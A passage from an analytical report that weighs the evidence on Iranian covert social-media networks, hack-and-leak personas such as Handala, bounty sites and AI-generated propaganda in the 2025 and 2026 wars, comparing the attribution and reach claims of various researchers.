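ISD found no evidence that a state was behind either network, though Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS material, as did Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador in Vienna. ISD couldn't tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause. Verified4War looks somewhat more commercial, because it often posted questions that invite replies, such as "do you stand with Iran". Its location labels also suggest the accounts were based outside Iran, though a VPN could have distorted them.

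### The fake Chinese, Russians and North Koreans

The BRICS4CLICKS accounts resemble the eight that Lesser and Kellie McSween, an FDD intern, had described a month earlier. Both sets posed as foreign news outlets, appeared to be in West Asia and constantly reposted each other. Some of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had "tv" in their handles, as did one of the FDD accounts that posed as North Korean. The two teams may well have been looking at parts of the same network, so their findings shouldn't count as evidence of two separate campaigns.

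One of the supposed Chinese accounts, created in February, had more than 100,000 followers by 11 March. A post by a fake North Korean account got over 1.5 million views. Five openly pro-Iranian accounts reposted the fake foreign accounts 123 times. Two of the five made 91 of those reposts, all of posts by a single fake North Korean account.

Lesser and McSween didn't treat these reposts as proof that the accounts were Iranian. In FDD's brief they still urged X to remove the accounts, arguing that fake nuclear threats are dangerous in a war whoever posts them.

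### Accounts aimed at Iranians and Israelis

The Basij network that Lesser documented in January attacked protesters inside Iran, so some of Iran's covert effort had nothing to do with Western opinion. The evidence linking the network to the state is about as good as Clemson's, and arguably better in one respect, because one user admitted to being a member.

Other reports on the same period gave larger numbers. Golden Owl, an independent research group, said it found thousands of coordinated accounts on X and Instagram that supported the Iranian state during the unrest, according to Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026). Lesser's later estimate for the Basij is compatible with this but doesn't confirm it, and Iran International strongly opposes Iran's government.

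In June, Israel's Diaspora Ministry reported dozens of Iranian accounts that posed as Israelis and exaggerated the damage from the war, according to Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026). Lesser had found Iranian accounts doing much the same in 2025, so the claim is plausible. But the ministry is part of a government that was fighting Iran and had an interest in blaming bad news on the enemy.

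### The suspicious accounts on Bluesky

In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to find out which pro-Iranian messages spread best. Its researchers chose 19 Bluesky accounts and collected 9,012 posts dated between 28 February and 31 March from their feeds. They used AI tools to sort the posts by theme, then a statistical model to estimate how each theme affected the number of reposts.

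| Theme | Average reposts | Reposts compared with the baseline, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions over the war in America and allied countries | 150 | About 41% more |
| Israel as the cause of the war | 54 | About 20% more |
| Iran as both a victim and a military success | 45 | About 35% fewer |

The "divisions" posts said, for instance, that Trump had started the war to distract from the Epstein files, or that the war was raising petrol and food prices. Gloomier posts also got more reposts, and those with insulting or hateful language got fewer.

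This fits Lesser's view that propaganda aimed at Americans works best when it joins arguments they are already having. "L.O.S.E.R." did that, unlike most boasts about Iranian missiles. But the finding depends on the accounts being Iranian, which CSIS explicitly doesn't claim.

The researchers chose accounts that Bluesky recommended and that resembled those in earlier studies of Iranian operations. They looked for anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump themes, bot-like posting, bursts of reposts, few reactions from real people, and links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. Only the links point specifically to Iran. An American who opposes the war, posts constantly about Gaza and has few followers would match most of the other criteria.

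Such Americans far outnumber Iranian operatives on Bluesky, so even a fairly accurate filter could catch mostly ordinary users. If there were 100 Iranian accounts among 100,000 loud opponents of the war, a filter that caught 90% of the Iranian accounts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag 90 Iranian accounts and about 1,000 innocent people.

The method is also partly circular. If researchers choose accounts because they criticise Trump and Israel, that criticism can't then serve as evidence of the messages in Iran's campaign. CSIS sometimes overlooked this problem. It took a cluster of posts with Australian political hashtags as a sign of a possible Iranian-linked campaign in Australia, although Australians discussing politics would produce the same cluster.

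Reposts may also have distorted the 41% figure. Only about 58% of the posts were the 19 accounts' own, and the rest were reposts from other users. People tend to repost what is already popular, so if the reposts were more often about American politics, the model may partly have measured how well other Bluesky users write about Trump.

A comparison with ordinary anti-war accounts would help explain this pattern. If their posts about Trump also outperformed their posts about Iranian missiles, the pattern would reflect the preferences of Bluesky's users rather than anything Iran did. That seems likely, because about half of Bluesky's web traffic came from the United States, where most people disapproved of the war.

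### Russian and Chinese amplification

The account investigations support Lesser's claims that Iran, Russia and China visibly promote each other's material and that nobody has shown that they plan this together.

Besides Ulyanov, Russian state television personalities shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, as did accounts associated with Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned influence operation. Russian outlets also amplified Iran's claims after it downed an American F-15 on 3 April. Graphika (2026), a company that studies online influence, found that they first repeated a claim by Tasnim, the IRGC's news agency, that Iran had captured a crew member. They then reported American statements that US forces had rescued him, and after that promoted Iran's denial of the rescue.

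An outlet following a shared plan would have had little reason to publish the American version. The sequence suggests instead that editors took each new claim as it arrived, preferring those that embarrassed Washington. The false capture story in the Lego video Lesser recalled had already circulated through Iranian state media, so the video's makers may not have invented it.

In FDD's brief of 19 March, Siskind and Chernin made the stronger claim that government-linked Iranian networks made most of the fake war videos and that Russian and Chinese media and online accounts spread them. None of the account studies supports the claim about who made the videos. The accounts Clemson studied shared AI images, but sharing an image doesn't show who made it. The two networks ISD studied had by far the largest audiences, and nobody has tied their operators to a government.

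The brief's evidence on China is also thin. Siskind and Chernin cite a Chinese state outlet that repeated a claim about a downed F-15 in March, which is a fair example of amplification. Their other two examples are posts by "pro-China" accounts, one with a fake picture of a downed American tanker aircraft and one saying that Netanyahu had fled Israel. Three days earlier, their colleague Lesser had shown that several accounts posing as Chinese were probably in West Asia. Without knowing who ran the two accounts, readers cannot tell whether China was amplifying Iran or someone else was posing as Chinese.

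Direct coordination would leave different traces, such as shared contractors, payments or leaked plans, and investigators sometimes find them. Meta discovered that Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, and a network run by ANO Dialog had outsourced work to the same contractor. Nobody has published comparable evidence connecting an Iranian operation with a Russian or Chinese one. Lesser's wording is therefore better supported than his colleagues', though such evidence could exist on servers that outsiders can't see.

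### The investigations compared

| Study | Sample | Method | Finding | Degree of state connection shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and Linvill | At least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky | Location labels, posting times, software, links to earlier networks | Fake Latinas, Scots, English and Irish switched to war propaganda within a day | Probably state-run; the evidence for Iran is stronger than for the IRGC |
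| Meta, March | 304 Facebook and Instagram accounts and Pages | Internal technical data and behaviour | Fake Americans won almost no real engagement before their removal in late 2025 | Iranian origin; no state body named |
| Meta, August | 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts | Internal technical data and behaviour | Fake Americans ran meme accounts with about 79,400 followers | Iranian origin; no state body named |
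| FDD's January study of the Basij | At least 289 X accounts | Identical posts within a minute, logos, one user's admission | Persian posts attacked protesters inside Iran | Probably state-run, through Basij members |
| FDD, March | 8 X accounts | Location labels, mutual reposts, identical posts | Fake Chinese, Russians and North Koreans threatened Iran's enemies | Unknown or profit-seeking |
| ISD, BRICS4CLICKS | 23 X accounts | Location labels, name changes, repost patterns | 772 million views in a month | State-amplified in part; operators unknown |
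| ISD, Verified4War | 18 X accounts | Location labels, name changes, repost patterns | 370 million views in a month | Unknown or profit-seeking |
| CSIS | 19 Bluesky accounts and 9,012 posts | Resemblance to earlier Iranian accounts, then a statistical model | Divisive posts got about 41% more reposts | None |

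## Hacking joined to psychological operations

The covert accounts relied only on words and pictures, but other Iranian operators used hacks, real or claimed, to frighten or embarrass people. American prosecutors have described several such operations in detail, so Lesser's claim that Iran combines propaganda with hacking has good support. Outsiders know much less about how far the hackers got and how their targets reacted.

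These operations usually follow the same sequence:

1. The operators get into a system or a private account, or claim to.
2. They announce it under an invented name, usually that of an independent activist group, and often publish some files as proof.
3. Other accounts and news outlets repeat the announcement.
4. The target feels exposed, and other people wonder whether they are next.

The invented activists, whom the Justice Department calls "faketivists", don't always need a successful hack. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), written with the US Treasury and Israel's cyber directorate, describes an Iranian group that worked under the company name Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan (ASA). The FBI judged that ASA mixed real intrusions with "exaggerated or fictitious claims" to increase their psychological effect. From April 2024,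 ASA also used a persona called Cyber Court to publicise the exploits of several supposed activist groups, all of which it ran itself.

### The streaming hijack of December 2023

In December 2023 hackers interrupted streamed television in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Britain with a report on the war in Gaza, presented by an AI-generated newsreader. They called the operation For Humanity. VOA's *Iranian Hackers Interrupt UAE Broadcasts With Deepfake News* describes the report as a deepfake. That term fits the newsreader, but the report also included unverified pictures, presented as showing Palestinians hurt or killed by Israeli forces, and some or all of them may have been real.

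Microsoft attributed the hijack to Cotton Sandstorm, its name for ASA, and said the IRGC ran the group. The hackers had posted Telegram videos of themselves getting into three streaming services. According to IranWire, Microsoft found that reports of disruption from viewers and news outlets matched the hackers' claims. The FBI later also blamed ASA but described the victim as a US-based streaming company. Both descriptions could be right if the company had customers abroad.

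The hijack and the use of AI are therefore well established. Neither Microsoft's account nor the FBI's gives the number of people who saw the newsreader.

### The Trump campaign's files

On 26 September 2024 a federal grand jury charged three men with hacking the Trump campaign, and the court unsealed the indictment the next day (Pompilio, 2024, *Indictment of Alleged Iranian Hackers of Trump Campaign Unsealed*). The indictment names Masoud Jalili (not the politician Saeed Jalili), Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi, and alleges that all three worked for the IRGC.

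The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* gives the alleged timetable. The men got into the accounts of people connected with the campaign in about May 2024. Between 27 June and 3 July, they emailed stolen material to three people they believed were associated with Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied. From late July to the end of August, they offered journalists files about Trump's possible running mates. The department mentions no resulting stories, so by its account the leak mostly failed.

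The indictment also alleges that the men had access to the email of a former official who had worked on Middle East policy, and collected details of that person's travel and lodgings. Such information is more dangerous than leaked campaign files because it could help someone plan an attack. Prosecutors connected this to the IRGC's wish to avenge Qasem Soleimani, the general the United States killed in 2020.

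### The $40 million bounty

On 29 June 2025 a leading Iranian cleric issued a religious edict calling for Trump's killing. Three days later a website named after the Arabic word for revenge appeared in internet records. The site showed Trump with a sniper's sight over his temple, and by 9 July its counter showed a claimed total of more than $40 million in pledges for his death.

Lesser and Maria Riofrio, an intern, traced the site for FDD. The site's software exposed one author's username, and they found a nearly identical username on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. The Eitaa account used the website's logo and gave a man's full name. An account in that name on another network listed an email address.

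The last and most convincing step relied on a hash that the website also exposed, a long code computed from the site author's email address. The same address always produces the same hash, and two different addresses practically never share one. Lesser and Riofrio computed the hash of the man's address, and it matched the one on the website.

This is strong evidence that the man worked on the site, but the evidence of a link to the state is much weaker. According to a 2021 profile, he had been a specialist at Iran's state radio and had produced a programme there, which suggests he once worked for IRIB. The profile doesn't show that IRIB, or anyone else in the government, asked him to make the website. On the five-step scale, he could have been an independent sympathiser.

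FDD could not verify the $40 million. Lesser told FDD's panel in May 2026 that people had offered used cars and the deeds to their farms, and argued that "it doesn't matter" whether the total was real, because someone might still act on it. He is right about the danger, but the total does matter as a measure of support for killing Trump, and people who make pledges don't have to pay anything until somebody tries to collect.

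No one has reported any hacking or use of AI in this case. The website was crude, and the man had made a game for it with a programming language designed for children. Others have since used the same tactic. In August 2026 a video claimed there was a $10 million bounty on Trump's son Barron. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Secret Service says it is aware of Iranian state media video* (2026) reported that media linked to the IRGC had apparently released it.

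### Handala and the attack on Stryker

The best-documented hacker persona of the 2026 war is Handala, which presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. According to SecurityWeek, security researchers already widely regarded it as a cover for MOIS hackers. The Justice Department said the same on 19 March, when it seized four websites it tied to the ministry.

Two of the sites belonged to Handala. MOIS had used one of the others in 2022 to claim the theft of documents from the government of Albania, which supported an exiled Iranian opposition group. The FBI connected the four through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. Handala's method was therefore more than three and a half years old when the war began.

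On 11 March hackers attacked Stryker, a medical equipment maker in Michigan. They wiped thousands of devices and briefly disabled the company's electronic ordering, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The attack also disrupted manufacturing and shipping, and Britain's National Health Service had to use an interim system for some orders. Stryker told regulators that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. The company said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that its navigation systems were unaffected and safe to use.

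Handala described a much bigger attack. Cyber Daily and Medical Device Network quoted its claims, and Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers, summarised what investigators found about the supposed theft.

| Handala's claim | What others have established |
|---|---|
| It wiped more than 200,000 systems | The attackers wiped thousands of devices |
| It destroyed 12 petabytes of data | No independent figure |
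| It took 50 terabytes of data | Investigators found no indication that any data left the company |

Stryker had a reason to play down the damage, but as a listed company it could face legal penalties for misleading investors. Handala risked nothing by exaggerating. The first two numbers are consistent with each other, since they imply 60 gigabytes per system, but someone inventing them could have made them consistent.

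The Justice Department said that MOIS used a Handala website to claim credit for an attack on a medical technology firm, which the department didn't name. This statement ties the ministry more firmly to the claim than to the attack. The same people probably carried out the attack and claimed it, since Handala claimed credit on the day it happened and the FBI lists destructive attacks among the operators' usual methods.

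Handala said it was retaliating for the bombing of the school in Minab, which also features in the pro-Iranian cartoons. This shared grievance doesn't show that the hackers and the cartoonists work together. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention Explosive Media.

### Threats to individuals

Handala also used stolen or supposedly stolen information to threaten people by name. Around 1 March, a day after Khamenei's death, someone using its email account told two people, one of them in the United States, that Handala had given their home addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and would pay $250,000 to whoever beheaded them. According to the Justice Department, Handala used the same account to send death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists.

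In the following days, Handala used its websites to target Israelis. On 6 March it published the names and confidential data of people it said worked for Israel's military, and urged supporters to "respond to these Zionist pigs yourselves". By 9 March it had posted personal information about roughly 190 people connected with the Israeli military or government, and warned that it was watching them and knew where they lived.

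The threats and the publication of personal data are well documented, but Handala's claims about its powers are not. The Justice Department put the word "partners" in quotation marks when referring to the cartel, and gave no sign that the cartel had agreed to anything. It also quoted, without confirming, Handala's boasts that it could find people through their iPhones and that it had stolen 851 gigabytes of data from a Hasidic Jewish community, including records of "witchcraft ceremonies".

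Recipients could hardly check any of this, but they had some reason to take it seriously. On 20 March the FBI warned that MOIS hackers were targeting journalists and dissidents, according to SOFX's *Iran and Russia Weaponized Encrypted Messaging Apps, FBI Warns in Same-Day Alerts* (2026). Brady's *FBI warns of malicious cyberactivity* reports that the bureau had traced the activity back to late 2023 and that victims had already suffered data leaks and reputational damage.

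View counts are a poor measure of threats like these. The 1 March email was meant for only two readers, but it may have harmed them more than any Lego video harmed anyone.

The United States was offering up to $10 million for information about hackers working for foreign governments. On 24 March Handala responded with a $50 million reward for killing Trump and Netanyahu, and the Iranian news agency Mehr repeated the offer, according to DarkOwl's *The Kill Trump Bounties*. There is no public evidence that Handala has $50 million.

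### Handala after the seizures

Handala kept operating after the Justice Department seized its websites. When the department announced the seizures, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promised to hunt down everyone responsible. Eight days later, Handala published photographs and correspondence from Patel's personal email. The FBI confirmed that hackers had targeted the account but said the material was old and contained no government information, according to Stephen N R (2026), in *From FBI chief to US jails*. Even without secrets, the leak could embarrass Patel so soon after his promise.

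Handala's most recent known operation targeted American jails. On 16 November the group emailed Reuters to say it had sent bomb threats to "prisons across the United States". Reuters reported on 4 December that officials had confirmed the threat at three jails, in Texas, Oklahoma and Iowa. It had appeared on the tablets that inmates use to contact their families. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters story as *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*.

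Handala gave Reuters about 130 gigabytes of data as proof. The sample included nearly 1,300 video and audio recordings of what seemed to be inmates' personal calls. The data appeared to come from jails, not prisons, and Reuters could not determine how many jails had lost data. Prodigy Solutions, which supplies technology to jails, had told officials in two states about a cybersecurity incident on the day of Handala's email. Its chief executive told Reuters the company could "neither confirm nor deny" a breach.

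Here Handala had real files and had reached the inmates' tablets, but the confirmed threats cover far less of the country than it claimed. It also got Reuters, a major news agency, to publicize the operation. Reuters had good reason to report bomb threats to jails, and it separated what it had confirmed from what it hadn't. But a headline about stolen data and bomb threats was still useful to a group that said it wanted to show that American security was an "illusion".

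Evidence about other wartime incidents is thinner. In April, people affiliated with the US Navy received threatening messages, and in July, more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota were targeted. Stephen N R lists both incidents as Iran-linked, but describes Iran's involvement in the second as only suspected. The security company DomainTools (2026) found credible evidence that MrHex, a persona that cooperates with Handala, had got into at least one industrial control system, but did not rule out that this was "disinformation for effect".

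### What AI added

Only the 2023 hijack centred on AI-generated content. AI supplied the presenter, but no one has shown that it also provided the access to the streaming services. The FBI found that ASA also used commercial AI tools to alter voices and make images. The Justice Department didn't mention AI in its announcements about the Trump campaign and Handala.

Handala's death threat contains mistakes that a chatbot would normally correct, "our great leaders death" and "the operatives who kills", which suggests that no chatbot polished it. The volunteers who posed as Israelis in 2025 did use ChatGPT to translate their messages, but nobody has reported that they hacked anything.

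There is better evidence of AI in the hackers' preparations. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by a company that sells information about cyber threats, gives several examples:

- A persona called Ababil of Minab, probably tied to MOIS, reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for an attack in April on Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.
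- Google found that an Iranian hacking group had given its Gemini chatbot a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond.
- During the January protests, hackers circulated false lists of dead protesters to trick activists into opening harmful files. The security company HarfangLab found traces of AI in the code, but also signs that its makers didn't understand it well.
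- A digital-rights group reported that someone had sent an activist a voice message imitating a senior executive of Iran International, apparently made with AI.

These examples support Recorded Future's conclusion that AI had mostly sped up what Iranian hackers were already doing. Its claim that AI had "almost certainly" made Iran's operations more effective is harder to show. A chatbot probably wrote some of the code used by several groups, because it contained emojis, which human programmers rarely put in code, but it's unclear whether the attacks would have failed without the chatbot. Recorded Future also discussed a May attack on an Israeli industrial refrigeration system, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that AI was involved.

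### Identity and psychological effect

An indictment is much better evidence of who carried out an operation than a persona's announcement. A grand jury must find probable cause before it can indict, and prosecutors commit themselves to named people, dates and acts that they may later have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. A persona is meant to hide its operators, who can claim whatever they like. Stolen files can show that the operators had access to a system, but not who they are.

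In August 2026 US prosecutors charged 17 people from an Iranian company over break-ins at universities, businesses and government agencies, according to ABC News' *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say* (2026). An indictment is still an allegation, since the grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and defendants who stay in Iran are unlikely to face a trial that would test the evidence. In the Handala case, the Justice Department needed a sworn statement and a court's approval to seize the websites, but its announcement names a ministry and no individual hackers. The department also made the accusation while the US was at war with Iran. The attribution to MOIS is still fairly strong, because private researchers had reached the same conclusion before the government announced it.

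None of these documents measures fear or lost trust. The opening of the 2024 indictment, reproduced in Iran Watch's *United States of America v. Masoud Jalili* (2024), says Iran was trying to "stoke discord" and erode confidence in American elections, but this is a claim about intent. To learn about effects, researchers would need to ask dissidents whether they had moved house or stopped publishing after a threat, or ask patients and inmates' families whether they still trusted the systems Handala had attacked. The Trump campaign case does include one observable reaction, which is that the three people who received the stolen material in the summer of 2024 didn't reply.

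## Comparison with the 12-day war of 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later. Lesser told RFE/RL that Iran's deepfakes during that war were "more focused on their domestic audience" and meant to convince Iranians that their forces were winning. He also said that Iran had used AI on foreigners for years without much success until 2026.

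The first claim fairly describes much of what state media did, but Iranians were also trying to influence foreign audiences. Whether the second is true depends on what counts as success. Some AI fakes from June 2025 got about as many views as the Lego videos later did, though nobody has shown that Iran made the fakes.

### State media in Persian and English

Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once* sorted nearly 58,000 articles from six outlets that support Iran's government or that the IRGC probably runs. Before the war, about 70% of the articles dealt with domestic matters such as sport and the weather. During the war, about 90% dealt with the fighting. Articles about national unity were almost absent before 13 June and common afterwards, which Graphika took as a sign that the outlets hadn't expected the attack.

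The share of articles in Persian fell from 86% before the war to 67% during it and 61% afterwards. Graphika saw this as a turn towards foreign readers, but its own article counts complicate the picture. Combined with the language percentages, they give these approximate numbers of articles per day:

| Language | 1 May to 12 June | 13 to 24 June | 25 June to 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 916 | 327 | 118 |
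| Arabic | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| English | 45 | 38 | 23 |
| Spanish | 34 | 27 | 29 |

Of these four languages, only Arabic gained articles during the war. The share of articles in foreign languages grew mainly because far fewer were in Persian. Some outlets may have struggled to publish under bombardment, but the totals fell further after the ceasefire, so Graphika may just have collected fewer articles. Two-thirds of the wartime articles were still in Persian, which fits Lesser's description.

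There was also a domestic effort on Telegram. In *Repression through anti-repression tools*, Kermani (2026) analysed 47,567 posts from 29 Iranian channels during the war and found that the channels constantly repeated each other's material. Political news channels were the hubs, but entertainment channels also held central positions and helped spread the government's line, often as jokes. Kermani found more propaganda than disinformation.

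State media also aimed AI fakes at audiences outside Iran. Factnameh, in an account of the "first AI war" published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes a video that the Tehran Times posted on X with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". It showed a ruined city from above and came from an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of destruction. The post stayed up after X users attached a correction. The Iranian outlets Fars News, Nour News and Shargh then published a "before and after" compilation of Tel Aviv in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated.

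The story that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s lasted longer. Graphika first found it on Press TV, within a day of the first Israeli strikes. Press TV cited an army statement, but the link to the statement led back to the same article. Over the following days the story grew to include more aircraft, captured pilots and plans to broadcast their confessions live. State television showed a picture of the wreckage with a misplaced Star of David and undisturbed grass around the crash site. It withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

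The Tehran Times and Press TV's main channel are in English, which makes them poorly suited to raising morale in Tehran. Iranian domestic television also carried the F-35 story, so the same falsehood reached audiences at home and abroad. Lesser's claim is reasonable if it covers many, but not all, of the fakes.

### How far the fakes spread

The 31 European fact-checking organisations that contributed to a brief by EDMO (2025) published 1,502 articles in June. Of these, 212 (14%) concerned Israel and Iran, compared with 147 on Ukraine.

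The Israel Internet Association reviewed 592 fact-checks from 23 countries and judged that 72% of the false claims helped Iran's side and 24% helped Israel's, according to Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025). Generative AI had produced about a fifth of the items, while 71% involved false connections or missing context, usually real material with a misleading caption. The researchers assessed who stood to gain from each claim, which doesn't establish who made it.

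BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports the largest audience figure, more than 100 million combined views across several platforms for the three most viewed fake videos. In *Lego Propaganda*, an article for IranWire, Tabriz (2026) attributes these videos to networks linked to the Islamic Republic, but BBC Verify's summary of its findings doesn't identify who made them.

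Many of those views must have come from outside Iran, which has about 90 million people and lost its internet connection for part of the war. Global Affairs Canada counted at least 83 million views for Explosive Media's videos in March 2026. If being seen abroad counts as success, AI material that favoured Iran had already succeeded in 2025. What was new in 2026 was that a known group in Tehran reached an audience of that size with its own work. This claim is narrower than Lesser's but better supported.

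### Operations against Israelis

Lesser himself supplied some of the evidence against a purely domestic reading. On FDD's panel, he described volunteers who posed as Israelis and learned on a public Telegram channel to translate their messages with ChatGPT. These volunteers were trying to demoralise people abroad.

Lesser said the lessons taught translation from Persian into English. Israelis mostly read Hebrew, so the posts may have been meant partly for foreigners following the war. His account shows that Iranians were trying to reach foreigners with AI's help, but he gave no figures for the network's size or audience, so it doesn't show that they succeeded.

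FakeReporter, an Israeli group that monitors disinformation, tracked eight networks that posted in Hebrew between 13 and 18 June. They spread fake videos of missile strikes and footage doctored to show Netanyahu boarding a flight to safety. Ynet's *Without firing a single shot* presents the campaign as Iran's, but some of the networks may have had other owners. After the ceasefire, most of the networks resumed attacking Netanyahu and his government, while the accounts that FakeReporter considered Iranian kept claiming victory.

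Ynet pointed out that many of the channels had only hundreds or thousands of views. FakeReporter replied that an operation can work by influencing a few journalists or activists. Its later experience gives this some support. In *Israel*, an article for the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, FakeReporter describes how pro-government Israelis with hundreds of thousands of followers shared content from Iran Hayom and similar operations. Some didn't much mind when FakeReporter told them where the content came from, because the content hurt their domestic opponents.

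FDD found that Iran Hayom created most of its channels in April 2025, two months before the 12-day war, and was still posting in Hebrew in 2026. Its operators had therefore planned to reach Israelis before the fighting began.

Iran also ran a wartime operation that did not need AI. According to researchers and official statements cited by The New York Times, it sent thousands of Israelis phone alerts in Hebrew telling them to avoid bomb shelters. The alerts claimed that militants planned to attack the people inside.

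Graphika also studied a group of X accounts that the Israeli government had attributed to Iran. The accounts pasted nearly identical patriotic messages in Persian. Their posts for foreigners, in languages including Bengali, German, Japanese and Norwegian, added memes and AI-generated images. If the accounts were Iranian, they are the clearest counterexample to Lesser's claim, because the AI images were part of the foreign campaign. But Graphika didn't check the attribution. The Jerusalem Post reported signs from the Israeli study, such as thousands of posts a day and little conversation, but these are better evidence of automation than of Iranian control.

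### The Scottish accounts that fell silent

In May and June 2025 Cyabra studied discussions of Scottish independence and Brexit on X, and judged that 26% of the profiles discussing independence were fake. According to Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation*, hundreds of these profiles stopped posting on 13 June and returned 16 days later, now praising Iran and mocking the West.

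Cyabra blamed the accounts' silence on an attack that had knocked out Iran's power grid. The UK Defence Journal, a news site that had been following some of the accounts independently, linked it to Iran's national internet blackout. Every account it was following stopped posting during the blackout and resumed when the connection came back. Location data from X later also pointed to Iran, and the site saw accounts go quiet again during another Iranian shutdown.

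The accounts posing as Scottish nationalists stopped posting both times Tehran lost its internet. Real Scottish nationalists would have had no reason to stop, so this is very good evidence that the operators were in Iran. It is less direct evidence that the state employed them, as Cyabra concluded, though few people in Iran would spend months arguing about Brexit for fun.

The accounts came back around 29 June, five days after the ceasefire, so an operation built to influence people in Britain contributed nothing during the war. In 2026, the similar accounts that Clemson studied were posting war propaganda within a day of the first strikes, despite a new blackout. Someone may have learned from 2025 to keep such operators connected.

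Cyabra attributes 224 million "potential views" and more than 126,000 engagements to just over 3,000 posts by the fake Scottish profiles. That is around 40 engagements per post, a respectable rate but far from viral. The potential views aren't comparable with BBC Verify's 100 million. The accounts used AI mainly for profile pictures, so they don't contradict Lesser's narrower point about deepfakes. He mentioned Iran's Scottish campaigns himself in the same interview.

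### The operation against Iran's government

Iranians were also targets of these methods. *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study by Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, identified more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. The researchers named the network PRISONBREAK after its best-known operation.

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which is notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of the prison's entrance being hit, and several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36 other accounts told people to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe. Most of these appeals got very few views, though one reached 46,000, and no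 crowd came.

Fittarelli and colleagues thought that an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one was most likely responsible. They considered US involvement less likely and didn't regard either as proven. Their main argument was that the operators seemed to know about the strike in advance. The timing of the first video alone doesn't prove this, because 48 minutes is long enough to make a short AI clip from a photograph. But a second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the bombing, and the network's posts had tracked Israel's campaign since 13 June. The network also promoted an openly pro-Israeli account.

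Its posting hours fit a working day in Israel, but they fit one in most of the Middle East, so they add little.

PRISONBREAK also helps to explain why Iran would have concentrated on its own people. While Israeli aircraft were bombing Tehran, accounts posing as Iranians were telling residents in Persian that their officials were fleeing and that they should withdraw their money. Whatever its aims in Scotland, a government in that position has an urgent reason to convince people at home that it is winning.

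### Explosive Media before the Lego videos

Explosive Media's early Persian videos drew few viewers. The group opened the accounts for them on 25 June 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada. The Canadian study describes the 12-day war as "then-ongoing" at the time, but the ceasefire had taken hold the day before. If these dates are right, the group played no part in the war's propaganda.

Other accounts give different dates. A BBC article carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline puts the group's first videos in early 2025. NDTV dates the Lego-style videos to June 2025, but it may be referring to other makers' work, since Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) mentions that Iranian government accounts had posted Lego-style videos before.

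Explosive Media's move from Persian to English is good evidence for Lesser's view that the focus shifted abroad. When Iran's internet began to return in late May 2026, the group reintroduced itself to Iranians on Telegram, where it had just over 17,000 subscribers. The National (2026) reported that it told them "we were waging a media war in Iran's favour with Lego videos". The group evidently assumed that many of them had missed the campaign.

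But it is hard to tell from these two stages what made the videos popular, because several things changed at once. In June 2025 Explosive Media was a new channel covering a war that had just ended. In March 2026 it changed its language and format and soon joined more platforms, all in the first weeks of a much bigger war.

### The two wars side by side

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | State media, covert networks, volunteers and many unknown makers | The same mix, with Explosive Media and other animators |
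| Language | Mostly Persian in state media; Hebrew, English and others elsewhere | English in the best-known videos; also Persian, Spanish and Hebrew |
| Format | Realistic AI scenes and old footage with false captions | The same, plus cartoons and rap songs |
| Audience | Iranians, Israelis and the wider region, with some effort in Britain | The same, with much more material about American politics |
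| Distribution | State outlets, Telegram and X; some covert accounts offline throughout the war | State outlets, embassies and large X networks; covert accounts active despite the blackout |
| Reach | Over 100 million views for three fakes by unidentified makers | At least 83 million views for Explosive Media in March; hundreds of millions for AI fakes |

Lesser attributes the difference to Iran having learned how to talk to Americans. That may be part of it, but the length of the war probably mattered at least as much. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the 2026 war, Explosive Media had been making Lego-style videos in English for only four days, and "L.O.S.E.R." had not yet come out. If the fighting had stopped then, few Americans might ever have heard of the group.

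Americans also had more reason to pay attention in 2026. The United States fought from the first day of that war, whereas in 2025 it joined two days before the end and struck three sites. Most Americans disapproved of how Trump handled the 2026 war, so a song mocking him over it could find an audience that a similar song might not have found in June 2025.

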